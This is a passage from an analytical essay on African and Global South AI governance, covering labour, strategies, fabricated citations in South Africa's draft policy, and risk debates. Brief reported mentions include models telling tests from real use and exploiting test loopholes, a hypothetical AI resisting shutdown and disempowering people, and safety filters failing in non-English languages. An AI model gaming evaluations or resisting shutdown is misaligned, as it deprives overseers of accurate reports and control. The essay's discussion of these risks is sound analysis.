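She uses some evidence carelessly. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook data, became notorious for its work on an American campaign in 2016, yet she presents Kenya's 2017 election as a testing ground for tools it later used in America and Britain. She also cites a study of African American English as showing that hate speech detection software flags African languages as toxic.

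### The people who label the data

The evidence on labour is more direct. AI companies need people to label examples and remove violent or hateful material, and outsourcing firms in African cities supply many of these workers. The best-known firm is Sama, based in San Francisco, whose Kenyan staff earned less than two dollars an hour for sorting disturbing text to help train ChatGPT.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2025) looks beyond this one firm. Five of the eight researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union and used to do such work. The team combined company websites with its own knowledge of the industry and identified 17 firms, ten of which currently have operations in Africa, spread over 43 countries. It found client information for only seven firms, whose clients were mostly in North America and Europe. Six of the 17 have their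 headquarters in Africa, so some of the middlemen in a trade described as colonial are African companies.

The team then sent a questionnaire through the union's network and received 81 replies. Not everyone answered every question.

- **Hours:** 38 of 62 people usually worked more than eight hours a day, although only 27 of 61 had contracts for such long days.
- **Pay:** 47 of 58 earned $500 a month or less, compared with average earnings in Kenya of $590. The researchers put the share at 72 percent, but they seem to have left out the five people who earned under $100. The correct figure is 81 percent.
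- **Contracts:** 42 of 63 had contracts of a year or less, and another seven had none.
- **Problems at work:** 56 of 63 complained of low pay, 54 of severe emotional stress, 52 of fear of reprisals if they spoke up, and 47 of a lack of psychological support.

These figures describe a narrow group. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work when they replied, nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. People with grievances are also more likely to answer a union's questionnaire. Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory and don't claim it represents the industry. Only three worked purely as data labellers. The others moderated social media, which feeds AI less directly, though platforms use moderators' decisions to train automated filters.

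The workers in the union, many of whom have university degrees, want to keep the work but with better pay, legal protection and recognition as skilled staff. This fits poorly with the colonial comparison, because they would lose their jobs if the Kenyan government expelled the outsourcing firms. The government has courted such firms to reduce youth unemployment, which weakens its position when it bargains over working conditions.

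Pidoux and colleagues point out that moderators in African cities mainly review content for English-speaking markets, while platforms devote few or no moderators to many African languages. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, calls for violence spread online with little to stop them. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* argues that the harm is also environmental, because mining and power-hungry data centres damage ecosystems already under strain from climate change.

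### What Ubuntu would change

Some Africans who object to imported values offer Ubuntu as an alternative. It is an ethical idea from southern Africa, usually summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Birhane refers to it when she criticises systems that reduce people to measurements. If relationships make someone who they are, a profile built from isolated data points leaves out much of that person.

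Ubuntu could change how AI policy treats consent. Under most privacy laws, a lending app that reads a borrower's phone needs the borrower's permission. In Ubuntu terms, the friends and relatives in the contact list also have a stake, so a community might need some say over how companies use shared data. Ubuntu also widens what counts as harm. Some loan apps in Kenya and Nigeria have messaged borrowers' relatives to shame them into paying, and a regulator who looked only at the accuracy of the credit score would miss the damage to the family. Ubuntu could also support giving a village a share of the proceeds from a speech model trained on its recordings.

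The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) gives a blunter account, in which Ubuntu "respects collective community over individuality". In the saying, other people make individuality possible, whereas the strategy ranks the group above the individual. A government could use that ranking to defend a scheme that suits most people and hurts a few. Birhane mentions Kenya's plan for biometric identity cards, which required documents that some ethnic and religious minorities had long struggled to obtain. The strategy does, however, put human rights and dignity first in the same list of principles.

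Ubuntu has other weaknesses as a basis for policy. The word comes from southern Africa and has close relatives in other Bantu languages, but no such roots in Morocco or Ethiopia. A continental policy that relies on it risks treating Africans as one culture, much as developers of Arabic models have treated Arabs. The concept also remains vague, and it appears only once in the African Union's fifteen areas for action, as an example in brackets. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) reports a more ambitious claim, that indigenous knowledge might be Africa's comparative advantage in AI. This is a theme of a series of working papers on digital governance that Geci Karuri-Sebina of the Wits School of Governance in Johannesburg has been discussing in public. Gaining that advantage would require models trained on indigenous knowledge, and few exist.

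### What the African Union and Kenya put on paper

Official African documents treat AI first as an opportunity. The African Union's Executive Council adopted the continental AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy aims to harness AI's benefits, address its risks, build skills and infrastructure, cooperate across borders and attract investment. About four of its fifteen areas for action deal mainly with rules or harms, and most of the others concern adoption, training, data, start-ups and funding.

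The strategy's economic case rests partly on inconsistent figures. It cites an estimate that AI could be worth up to $1.5 trillion to Africa and equates this with 6 percent of the continent's GDP, but Africa's GDP is only about $3 trillion a year, so $1.5 trillion would be about half. A separate calculation puts the possible gain from generative AI at $110 billion to $220 billion a year, but it assumes that Africa will capture 5 percent of the estimated global gain. The drafters admit that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

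The dangers they list include biased data, lost jobs, disinformation, surveillance, deepfakes and harm to indigenous knowledge. They ask the African Union Commission to hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security and to study the short-, medium- and long-term risks. They also want member states to regulate the safety of "advanced and complex" systems. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already called on states to keep AI under human control and to make this a principle of human rights law. That resolution was about protecting rights and didn't address AI improving itself.

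African Union officials seldom go as far as the critics. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, Lerato Mataboge, called AI an enormous opportunity that could widen inequality and threaten sovereignty if Africans didn't shape it. An economist writing about her speech in allAfrica's *The AI Divide* went further, warning that Africa could become a "data colony" of systems built in Silicon Valley and China.

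Kenya's government does use the critics' vocabulary. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) draws on interviews, town hall meetings and an online survey, and lists eight concerns of Kenyans, beginning with jobs and the digital divide. The third, on data sovereignty and privacy, includes widespread worry about "data colonialism and extractive practices by big tech companies". The strategy also recommends building local AI rooted in Kenyan values to protect against foreign systems that may not suit the country.

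Birhane wants a different business model, whereas Kenyan ministers want a bigger share of the existing business. According to the International Science Council (2026), the strategy mainly aims to turn Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter. If that worked, Kenyan companies might one day collect data from Ugandans, and Birhane's objections would apply to those companies too.

The strategy acknowledges support from the German, British and Canadian governments' development bodies and the European Union. Kenyan officials still wrote about data colonialism, but they accused companies and none of the donors. Their list of concerns doesn't mention AI escaping human control or helping to make weapons. The closest concern is that AI might develop faster than the government can regulate it.

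### Thirty-five speeches and thirteen strategies

Two documents can't show how African governments talk in general. To find out, Iluobe and Selvan gathered 35 speeches, press releases and public statements for their July 2026 essay, *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* Ten governments and the African Union issued these between 2023 and 2026. They also collected national AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union's own strategy.

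They read each document in full and rated it by judgement. They had considered software that sorts texts by topic, but they had too few documents, in too many styles and languages, for it to work reliably. Each strategy received four ratings:

1. **Tone:** enthusiastic (AI as an opportunity), instrumental (a development tool that needs managing) or cautious (a field that calls for restraint).
2. **Development:** how strongly the document presents AI as a source of economic change and better public services.
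3. **Safety:** how prominent ethics, governance and risk are.
4. **Depth:** how specific the document is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

Iluobe and Selvan also sorted governments into three groups based on their speeches and statements. "Development champions" mostly talk about growth, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

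All 14 strategies scored high on development, and every one except Mauritania's had substantive depth. In speeches and statements, development was high everywhere but Morocco, where it was medium. Safety varied much more:

| | Strategy: tone | Strategy: safety | Speeches: tone | Speeches: safety | Speeches: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | Cautious | High | Governance advocate |
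| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Enthusiastic/instrumental | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium | Strategic balancer |
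| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Mixed | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Enthusiastic/instrumental | Low | Development champion |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
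| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |

Only Morocco's and Nigeria's strategies rate high on safety, and six countries' strategies rate low. Ministers in Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia gave risk less attention in public than it gets in their national strategies, perhaps because they were speaking largely to investors. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

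A government can have a high safety rating without worrying about catastrophe. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased software, surveillance and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, which include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Nearly all the safety discussion they found was about proximate risks. Some African researchers put catastrophic risk first, but governments mostly haven't followed them.

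Technological dependence, Birhane's central complaint, also counts as a structural risk in this scheme, and Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to it in official documents. Loss of control is largely missing too. The limited attention to dependence suggests that the fear of digital colonialism, though prominent among scholars and campaigners, has had limited influence on what governments write. This result depends on what counts as "sustained", however, since Iluobe and Selvan note that Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems of governance.

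The collection has only thirty-five speeches and statements from eleven sources, about three each, which is too few to rank Zambia reliably below Ghana. It leaves out material that was hard to translate and occasions when AI wasn't the main topic, and most African countries have no AI strategy to include. Governments can also promise more in a strategy than their ministries will do, as Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge.

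The ratings have several weaknesses. Iluobe and Selvan report no second reader who rated the same documents independently, so nobody knows how often another person would have chosen "medium" over "medium-high". They don't list the strategies they rated, which matters for South Africa because its government had withdrawn its draft by then. Their introduction counts twelve national strategies, but the method and the table have thirteen. The commentary describes Nigeria as intermediate on safety, although its strategy got the top rating. They thank attendees of a conference on effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on catastrophic risk, and they want African governments to do more about safety. A reader with other priorities, such as a finance ministry official, might have rated the strategies more generously. The main pattern probably holds, since another reader would be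 unlikely to find that development came second.

Iluobe and Selvan partly accept the explanation that safety is a luxury for governments short of money for clinics and schools, but reply that disinformation and surveillance have already arrived. During Kenya's 2022 election, doctored audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tension. They also worry that choices made now about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. This argument is persuasive for dependence on foreign infrastructure, but less so for rogue AI systems, which an African regulator could do little to prevent alone.

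### South Africa's invented citations

South Africa came close to adopting a detailed policy and then had to start again. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the government gazette on 10 April 2026. The department proposed an AI ethics board, an ombudsperson to hear complaints, and supercomputers that small companies could use. It tied data sovereignty and fairness to redressing the country's historical inequalities. According to The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework*, the draft also included a state-backed insurance fund for people harmed by AI, modelled on the fund that compensates victims of road accidents.

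Two weeks later the news site News24 reported that some of the academic journals in the reference list didn't exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he thought the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible. At least six of the 67 academic references were fabricated, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). Other references were odd choices. For example, a footnote to the general explanation of machine learning cites a paper on predicting Nepal's stock market.

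South Africa has been slow to replace the draft. The cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) notes that the formal notice is dated 12 June. In September Malatsi promised the cabinet a new draft by the end of the financial year in March 2027, and made the admission that gave Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) its title. By the end of October an official was saying that the public wouldn't see the new version before that March, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026). Under the withdrawn draft's timetable, the government should have been introducing rules for high-risk uses by then.

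False references don't make an ombudsperson or an insurance fund a bad idea, and the SAIIA article judges much of the substance sound. But they do show that officials may trust ordinary AI tools too much, a danger that neither critics of digital colonialism nor people worried about catastrophe usually emphasise. The problem isn't unique to Africa. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) counts South Africa among several governments that AI-generated errors have embarrassed.

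### Sovereignty on rent, and electricity first

Some African critics think governments deceive themselves about sovereignty. Moloto uses the South African scandal to introduce Karuri-Sebina's argument that the continent's leaders are sleepwalking into a new technological subjugation. Foreign companies supply most of Africa's cloud services, and she thinks governments mistake using digital tools for controlling them. The SAIIA article calls the sovereignty of South Africa and most of the continent "rented". It defines sovereignty as a country's ability to choose its dependencies, and argues that data-protection laws and national strategies leave the machines in foreign hands.

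Both critics agree with Birhane about Africa's dependence, but they disagree with ministers, who treat a published strategy as a step towards independence. Their criticism is fair when a strategy has no budget, but less so for data-protection laws, which can restrain even a foreign company that owns every server if the regulator has enough staff to enforce them. The SAIIA article recommends that countries pool computing power, which few African governments could afford to build alone.

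Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and investor, goes further, saying in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks widespread access to electricity (quoted by Iluobe and Selvan). About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no power at home. Data centres need far more electricity than phones, which weakens the argument, often made by supporters of AI, that Africans can skip stages of development as they did when they went straight to mobile phones without landlines. In May 2026 Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre because it would have taken a third of the country's generating capacity, according to the SAIIA article.

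Elumelu's view is therefore a strong argument against prestige projects but a much weaker one against AI in general. A farmer without electricity at home can charge her phone once a day at a kiosk and use it to ask a chatbot about a sick cassava plant. She can also receive a doctored recording on that phone the night before an election.

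## Is catastrophic risk a foreign priority?

A farmer who charges her phone at a kiosk may see an international summit about AI escaping human control as other people's business. Some scholars and campaigners go further and argue that the "AI safety" agenda harms poorer countries. In their view, it occupies regulators with speculative dangers, draws attention from low pay, monopoly and surveillance, and gives rich governments an excuse to withhold chips and models. Other researchers, many of them African, reply that a catastrophe would also affect the poorest countries, and that those countries have more influence over the outcome than they are using.

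### Redlines and baselines

On 18 February 2026, on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, the Indian digital-rights organisation IT for Change held a roundtable with partners from several continents. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), a summary of the discussion, explains that governments tend to regulate AI with redlines, which forbid particular uses such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Participants also wanted baselines, meaning conditions on labour, ecology, public accountability and the sharing of value that would apply at every stage of making and selling AI. A company that broke one of these conditions would be treated as having crossed a redline.

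They argue that a handful of companies control the chips, cloud services and data that everyone else's AI needs, so a start-up in Nairobi depends on those companies whatever it builds. In their view, redlines apply late, when somebody uses a system, and don't change who owns these resources. They say talk of AI safety further narrows regulators' attention to technical and often speculative risks, "at the expense of addressing ongoing structural inequalities".

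The claim about ownership is well supported. More than two-thirds of AI researchers now work in the private sector, up from less than half in 2001, and Microsoft has invested over $13 billion in OpenAI. The claim about AI safety is weaker. Shobhit S. and Sanjay blame the concentration partly on poor enforcement of competition law, a problem much older than the Bletchley summit. To show that focusing on safety crowds out other work, they would need an example of a regulator neglecting a monopoly case because of it.

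Some of the new redlines are also hard to use. One forbids market structures that entrench technology and capital in a small number of firms. That rule would outlaw the AI industry as it stands, and governments would disagree about where to begin. A ban on making a bioweapon with AI is fairly easy to interpret by comparison, and nothing in the proposal requires anyone to drop it.

### A seat at the table

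If the agenda is too narrow, inviting more people to set it may not broaden it. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution can include people from poorer countries while the harms they came to discuss continue. For example, a standards body might invite a Kenyan delegate and mention her in its annual report without changing its budget or how votes are allocated. According to figures cited by Png, who was then at the Oxford Internet Institute, Europe and North America produce 58 percent of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa produces 1.4 percent.

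She wants people from the Global South to challenge institutions that exclude them, contribute expertise on how risks play out locally, and propose other ways to govern AI, such as cooperation among poorer countries. She also argues that these countries have not always been bystanders, since they helped to shape international norms during decolonisation.

The paradox is a useful warning but hard to disprove. If delegates gain nothing, it holds, and if they gain something, a critic can call the gain superficial. A fairer test is whether they change the agenda or the spending. India hosted a summit and shaped its agenda, and the closing declaration mentioned neither "risk" nor "safety". This did not satisfy critics who had complained that safety was an obstacle. Two months later, Shobhit S. and Sanjay still described mainstream governance as "narrowly framed".

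Other critics object less to discussing catastrophic risk than to ranking it above other dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for treating extinction as the most important risk, and argues that this attracts investment in the digital economy "with colonial injustices as collaterals". It adds that nobody should play down existential risks entirely. The claim about investment is doubtful, because companies have many commercial reasons to spend money on AI, and frightened politicians may regulate it instead of funding it.

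In an opinion article for the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, a senior state attorney at the justice ministry asks who "we" are when experts warn about "our" future. A credit system built on Western norms might refuse a West African family a loan for a funeral because it sees the expense as irresponsible. The attorney thinks people must confront such exclusion before the question of humanity's survival, but also calls it dangerous for poorer countries to wait until they feel ready to join the debate.

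### Security through scarcity

The charge that safety is used to justify withholding technology is more concrete, because there are rules to examine. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) uses its title phrase for the belief that an AI system's danger is proportional to the computing power used to train it. Officials like this measure because they can count chips and license shipments, while intentions are hard to see. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 his administration went further with a framework that gave allies easy access to advanced chips, denied them to rivals and set quotas for most other countries.

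Within four months the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, conclude that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, and so used "security" to describe whichever threshold suited it.

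They argue that this harms poorer countries in two ways. A country that can't buy chips has to rent AI from American companies. They call this "enforced technological underdevelopment". The thresholds also don't cover the small systems that already endanger people there, such as imported surveillance tools and biometric checks that wrongly shut people out. Small systems can also be deadly. Ukrainian forces use models with a few million parameters on hardware about fourteen times less powerful than the chips sold to China.

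This argument treats reporting thresholds for large training runs and chip quotas as if they were the same. A reporting threshold hardly affects a small laboratory. The 4,096 chips that Sarvam used in India, each performing at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to run non-stop for about nine months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A chip quota could stop a government from building a national data centre, but the United States withdrew its quotas before companies had to comply with them, and Africa's shortage of computing has at least as much to do with money and electricity. The complaint is stronger for models, because an American order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals, Indians as well as citizens of rival countries, from Anthropic's most advanced systems.

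Gupta and Reddie take weapons seriously. They propose defining "weaponization" to cover any system able to design new pathogens, whatever its maker intended, and they want regulators to test what systems can do instead of counting chips. People who put catastrophic risk first could accept most of this. But Gupta and Reddie's examples come largely from the battlefield, and computing power may be a better guide to which general-purpose models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

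### How a bystander could matter

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, the African researchers Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) complain that work in their own field, the governance of catastrophic AI risk, concentrates on the United States, China and Europe. All three belong to ILINA, a Kenyan research programme on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, advertised policy jobs with a preference for specialists in the US, the EU, Britain and China.

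They start from the premise that AI which outperforms the best people, makes plans and understands its strategic situation could cause a global catastrophe. They treat this as plausible and don't argue for it. They then make four claims about how countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect the outcome:

1. **Training sites.** Companies may train dangerous models on supercomputers or in data centres in these countries, where local law applies.
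2. **Human feedback.** Much of the rating of answers in post-training could take place in poorer countries, whose governments could set conditions for it.
3. **Adaptation.** When developers release powerful models openly, someone in these countries could turn one into something riskier.
4. **International rules.** Poorer countries have shaped treaties before, often by popularising a story. In climate talks they argued that moving away from carbon would hold back growth, and in disputes over patents they argued that public health comes first.

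The claim about training sites has held up, at least in the Gulf, given Abu Dhabi's plans to host OpenAI. The claim about feedback now looks weak, because an outsourcing firm can move to another country and developers use models to do much of the rating, as the Fanar team did in Qatar. Adaptation is a real concern, but removing a model's safeguards is usually easier than giving it new abilities.

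Abungu and colleagues base their claim about treaties on an analogy with climate change. Poorer countries had leverage over climate change partly because their own emissions mattered, but few of them have a frontier AI company to restrain. Abungu and colleagues also asked what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development, and governments have since moved in that direction. Every African strategy that Iluobe and Selvan rated scored high on development. A bloc of countries with this view could help defeat limits on AI even if it couldn't write them.

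### Six dangers

Having influence over a danger doesn't give a country a reason to care about it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) offered reasons in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They expected AI systems to match or surpass people at economically valuable work within five to ten years, and they paired what such systems could do with weaknesses that many poorer countries share.

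- **Economy:** Cheap labour is these countries' main advantage in trade. If AI does the work of call centres and factories, foreign companies may take it home.
- **War:** Outside powers already supply drones to the factions in Sudan, and could supply AI weapons in the same way. AI could also help armed groups make biological weapons.
- **Repression:** AI agents could watch dissidents without a break and would be less likely than soldiers to disobey orders. Courts and privacy regulators are often too weak to object.
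- **Manipulation:** People in several large developing countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and many have had less schooling.
- **Culture:** Models trained mostly on Western material could spread into every office and school, and local adaptation might not change their basic values.
- **Mass death:** Developers can't yet guarantee that a system will pursue the goals they intended. A system with the wrong goals might resist being switched off, gather resources and disempower people, and in the worst case everyone could die.

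Cultural subordination and extinction appear here on one list, which undercuts the idea that a person must choose between them. The first five dangers arise when AI works well for somebody else, and don't require it to escape anyone's control. A government that solved the control problem would remove the danger of mass death but might make repression worse. The writers half acknowledge this when they say that autocrats would want AI agents "if controllable".

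Abungu and colleagues mostly show what could happen and seldom estimate how likely it is. They say little about the possibility that cheap expertise would help countries with few doctors or engineers more than it helps rich ones. Their evidence on manipulation is thin, since trusting AI isn't the same as being easy to fool, and their literacy figure comes from a safari company's charitable foundation. Weak institutions also don't explain why poorer countries should worry more about extinction, which would kill everyone. For that risk, they appeal to justice, because most of the benefits of AI go elsewhere, and to the concern for future generations in many African traditions.

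They admit that domestic rules would do little, because people can reach foreign systems over the internet and the data centres may be abroad. They recommend expert study groups, national policies and coalitions that press Western governments and companies. They also appeal to researchers and civil society, perhaps because their other recommendations rely on the same governments that, according to the section on repression, might use AI against their citizens.

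### An African agenda that starts from sovereignty

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine the two positions. The paper has 25 co-authors, including Abungu and Adan, and most of them work at African institutions. It argues that outsiders, first colonial states and now technology companies, have long undermined African sovereignty, so Africa has "every historical and policy reason to focus on sovereignty". Foreign companies own the systems and foreign institutes test them. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it difficult for Africans to test frontier models themselves. On this reasoning, Africa must be able to inspect the AI it uses to keep its people safe from it.

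They propose policy centred on the rights of the most vulnerable people, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum. They base their case for urgency on an index of responsible AI, which found evidence of work on safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. That figure is generous, because a country needed only one activity by a government or private group to count. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three index categories, partly because a government plan called for a future AI plan that would ensure safety. The index came out in 2024, before Kenya published its AI strategy.

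Segun and colleagues use "loss of control" in one of their headings, but the text below it is about drones that kill civilians, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and jihadist groups that might hijack military systems. In each case people lose control of a weapon to other people. Segun and colleagues also cite Anthropic's experiments on AI agents that turn against their employers, but to support a remark about unreliable models.

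Sovereignty is therefore a good foundation for only part of their agenda. It would help a government inspect or refuse a foreign company's credit-scoring system, but it wouldn't make a dangerous model safer, and a country that owned such a model would still have to control it. The proposed institute would help with both tasks. Safety filters built for English have failed badly in Arabic, and testers who work in Hausa or Amharic might find that a model gives help with a poison in those languages that it refuses to give in English.

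The argument doesn't divide neatly by hemisphere either. Png wrote at Oxford, Gupta and Reddie work in California, and Abungu argued for taking extinction seriously while he was a doctoral student at Cambridge. A priority doesn't become foreign to Kenya just because a Kenyan studied it in Britain, and the same is true of the theory of digital colonialism, some of whose best-known proponents taught in America.

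### The International AI Safety Report

The main scientific summary of the dangers is also the most international document in this debate. It belongs to a series of reports that governments commissioned at Bletchley and that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February, in time for the New Delhi summit.

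They warn that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Hackers, including some linked to states, were using AI in real attacks. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In April, Chinese scientists joined Bengio in a further warning about cyberattacks.

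A pathogen made with AI's help could spread well beyond the countries that build AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so many countries could face the danger while getting few of the benefits. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" that is hardest for small ministries. Officials who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but the harm may come before they have proof.

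India, China, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all nominated experts to the document's advisory panel. G42 and HUMAIN were among the companies that reviewed drafts. In a foreword, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, welcomed thresholds for dangerous capabilities and linked safety to fair access to computing and data. The document therefore had input from well beyond Britain and America, though the panel gave only technical feedback and most of the writers work at Western institutions.

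The critics can point to the 2026 edition, which dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, all covered in 2025, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. This is close to what Shobhit S. and Sanjay predict and what Png's paradox describes, since the countries kept their seats while the subject narrowed. Bengio and colleagues reply that they consulted widely and wanted to complement a new United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. They also kept chapters on jobs and on human autonomy. The UN panel's value to the critics depends on whether governments give it as much attention as they give the report.

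### What people say they fear

*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) lists existential risk among Western concerns. It lists state control and surveillance as concerns for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt, and describes AI in South Africa and Kenya mainly as a tool for social good. Opinion polls can test such generalisations, but few include questions about AI escaping human control.

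The most relevant poll was conducted in 2026 by the British firm Public First. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that it covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa but not China, Kenya or the Gulf states. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Loss of human control was one of the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control". Zhang and Johnson don't break down the fear of losing control by country. Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians, so this fear may have come disproportionately from North America and Europe, but it could also be common among Nigerians who expect more good than harm.

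Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) has better samples but a less useful question. Between January and April 2025, interviewers spoke face to face with nationally representative samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, where online panels miss a large share of the population. They asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, so someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who dislikes customer service chatbots would give the same answer. Only 19 percent of Indians were more concerned than excited, compared with 50 percent of Americans and a median of 34 percent across 25 countries.

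Many respondents also knew little about AI. According to the Pew figures in Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about it, against roughly half in Japan, Germany and France. Indian city-dwellers seem better informed and more worried. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 45 percent of people in Indian metropolitan areas called AI a serious threat to society, compared with 36 percent in Australia and 28 percent in Singapore. India's calm in the Pew survey may not last, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 points there between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country it tracked.

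Survey wording can also make concern about catastrophic risk look greater than it is. Ipsos (2025) asked 13,515 people whether AI would increase or decrease "the control people have over their own lives". The question concerns personal autonomy, though it could be mistaken for one about humans losing control of AI. A gig worker managed by an algorithm could answer "decrease" without having thought about rogue machines. The clearest worry in these countries is about data. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that nearly everyone surveyed in India, Kenya and South Africa was worried about how others handle their data, which supports the critics' view of what matters most to people now.

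The evidence on public attitudes to AI in China and the Gulf covers trust and jobs but includes almost nothing on loss of control. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to its *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the most trusting and positive, while 70 percent of people overall thought AI needed regulation. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), about half of internet users in China and two-thirds in India agreed that AI might replace their jobs. People in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust a technology their government promotes.

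The surveys show that people in these countries are fairly hopeful about AI and worry about their data and their jobs. Pollsters have rarely asked them a clear question about losing control of AI, so the surveys don't show that they dismiss catastrophe. A pollster could ask such a question in Hausa, Hindi and Arabic for very little money.

### Do the two concerns compete?

Part of the critics' charge can be tested, namely that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. They then rated different risks.

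Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

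*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. For example, lawmakers didn't abandon present problems, since California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes during the debate about extinction. But California has a large legislature and plenty of staff. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists might not be able to follow a treaty on frontier models and inspect data-labelling firms at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that the experiments concern individuals and don't show how institutions set agendas and spend money.

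In the regions themselves, both safety and the critics' concerns seem to lose out to growth. Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments gave little sustained attention to technological dependence or loss of control because they focused mostly on growth. India's publicity office left both market concentration and loss of control out of its summary of the national guidelines. If safety were crowding out the critics' concerns in these capitals, at least one of the two should be getting more attention.

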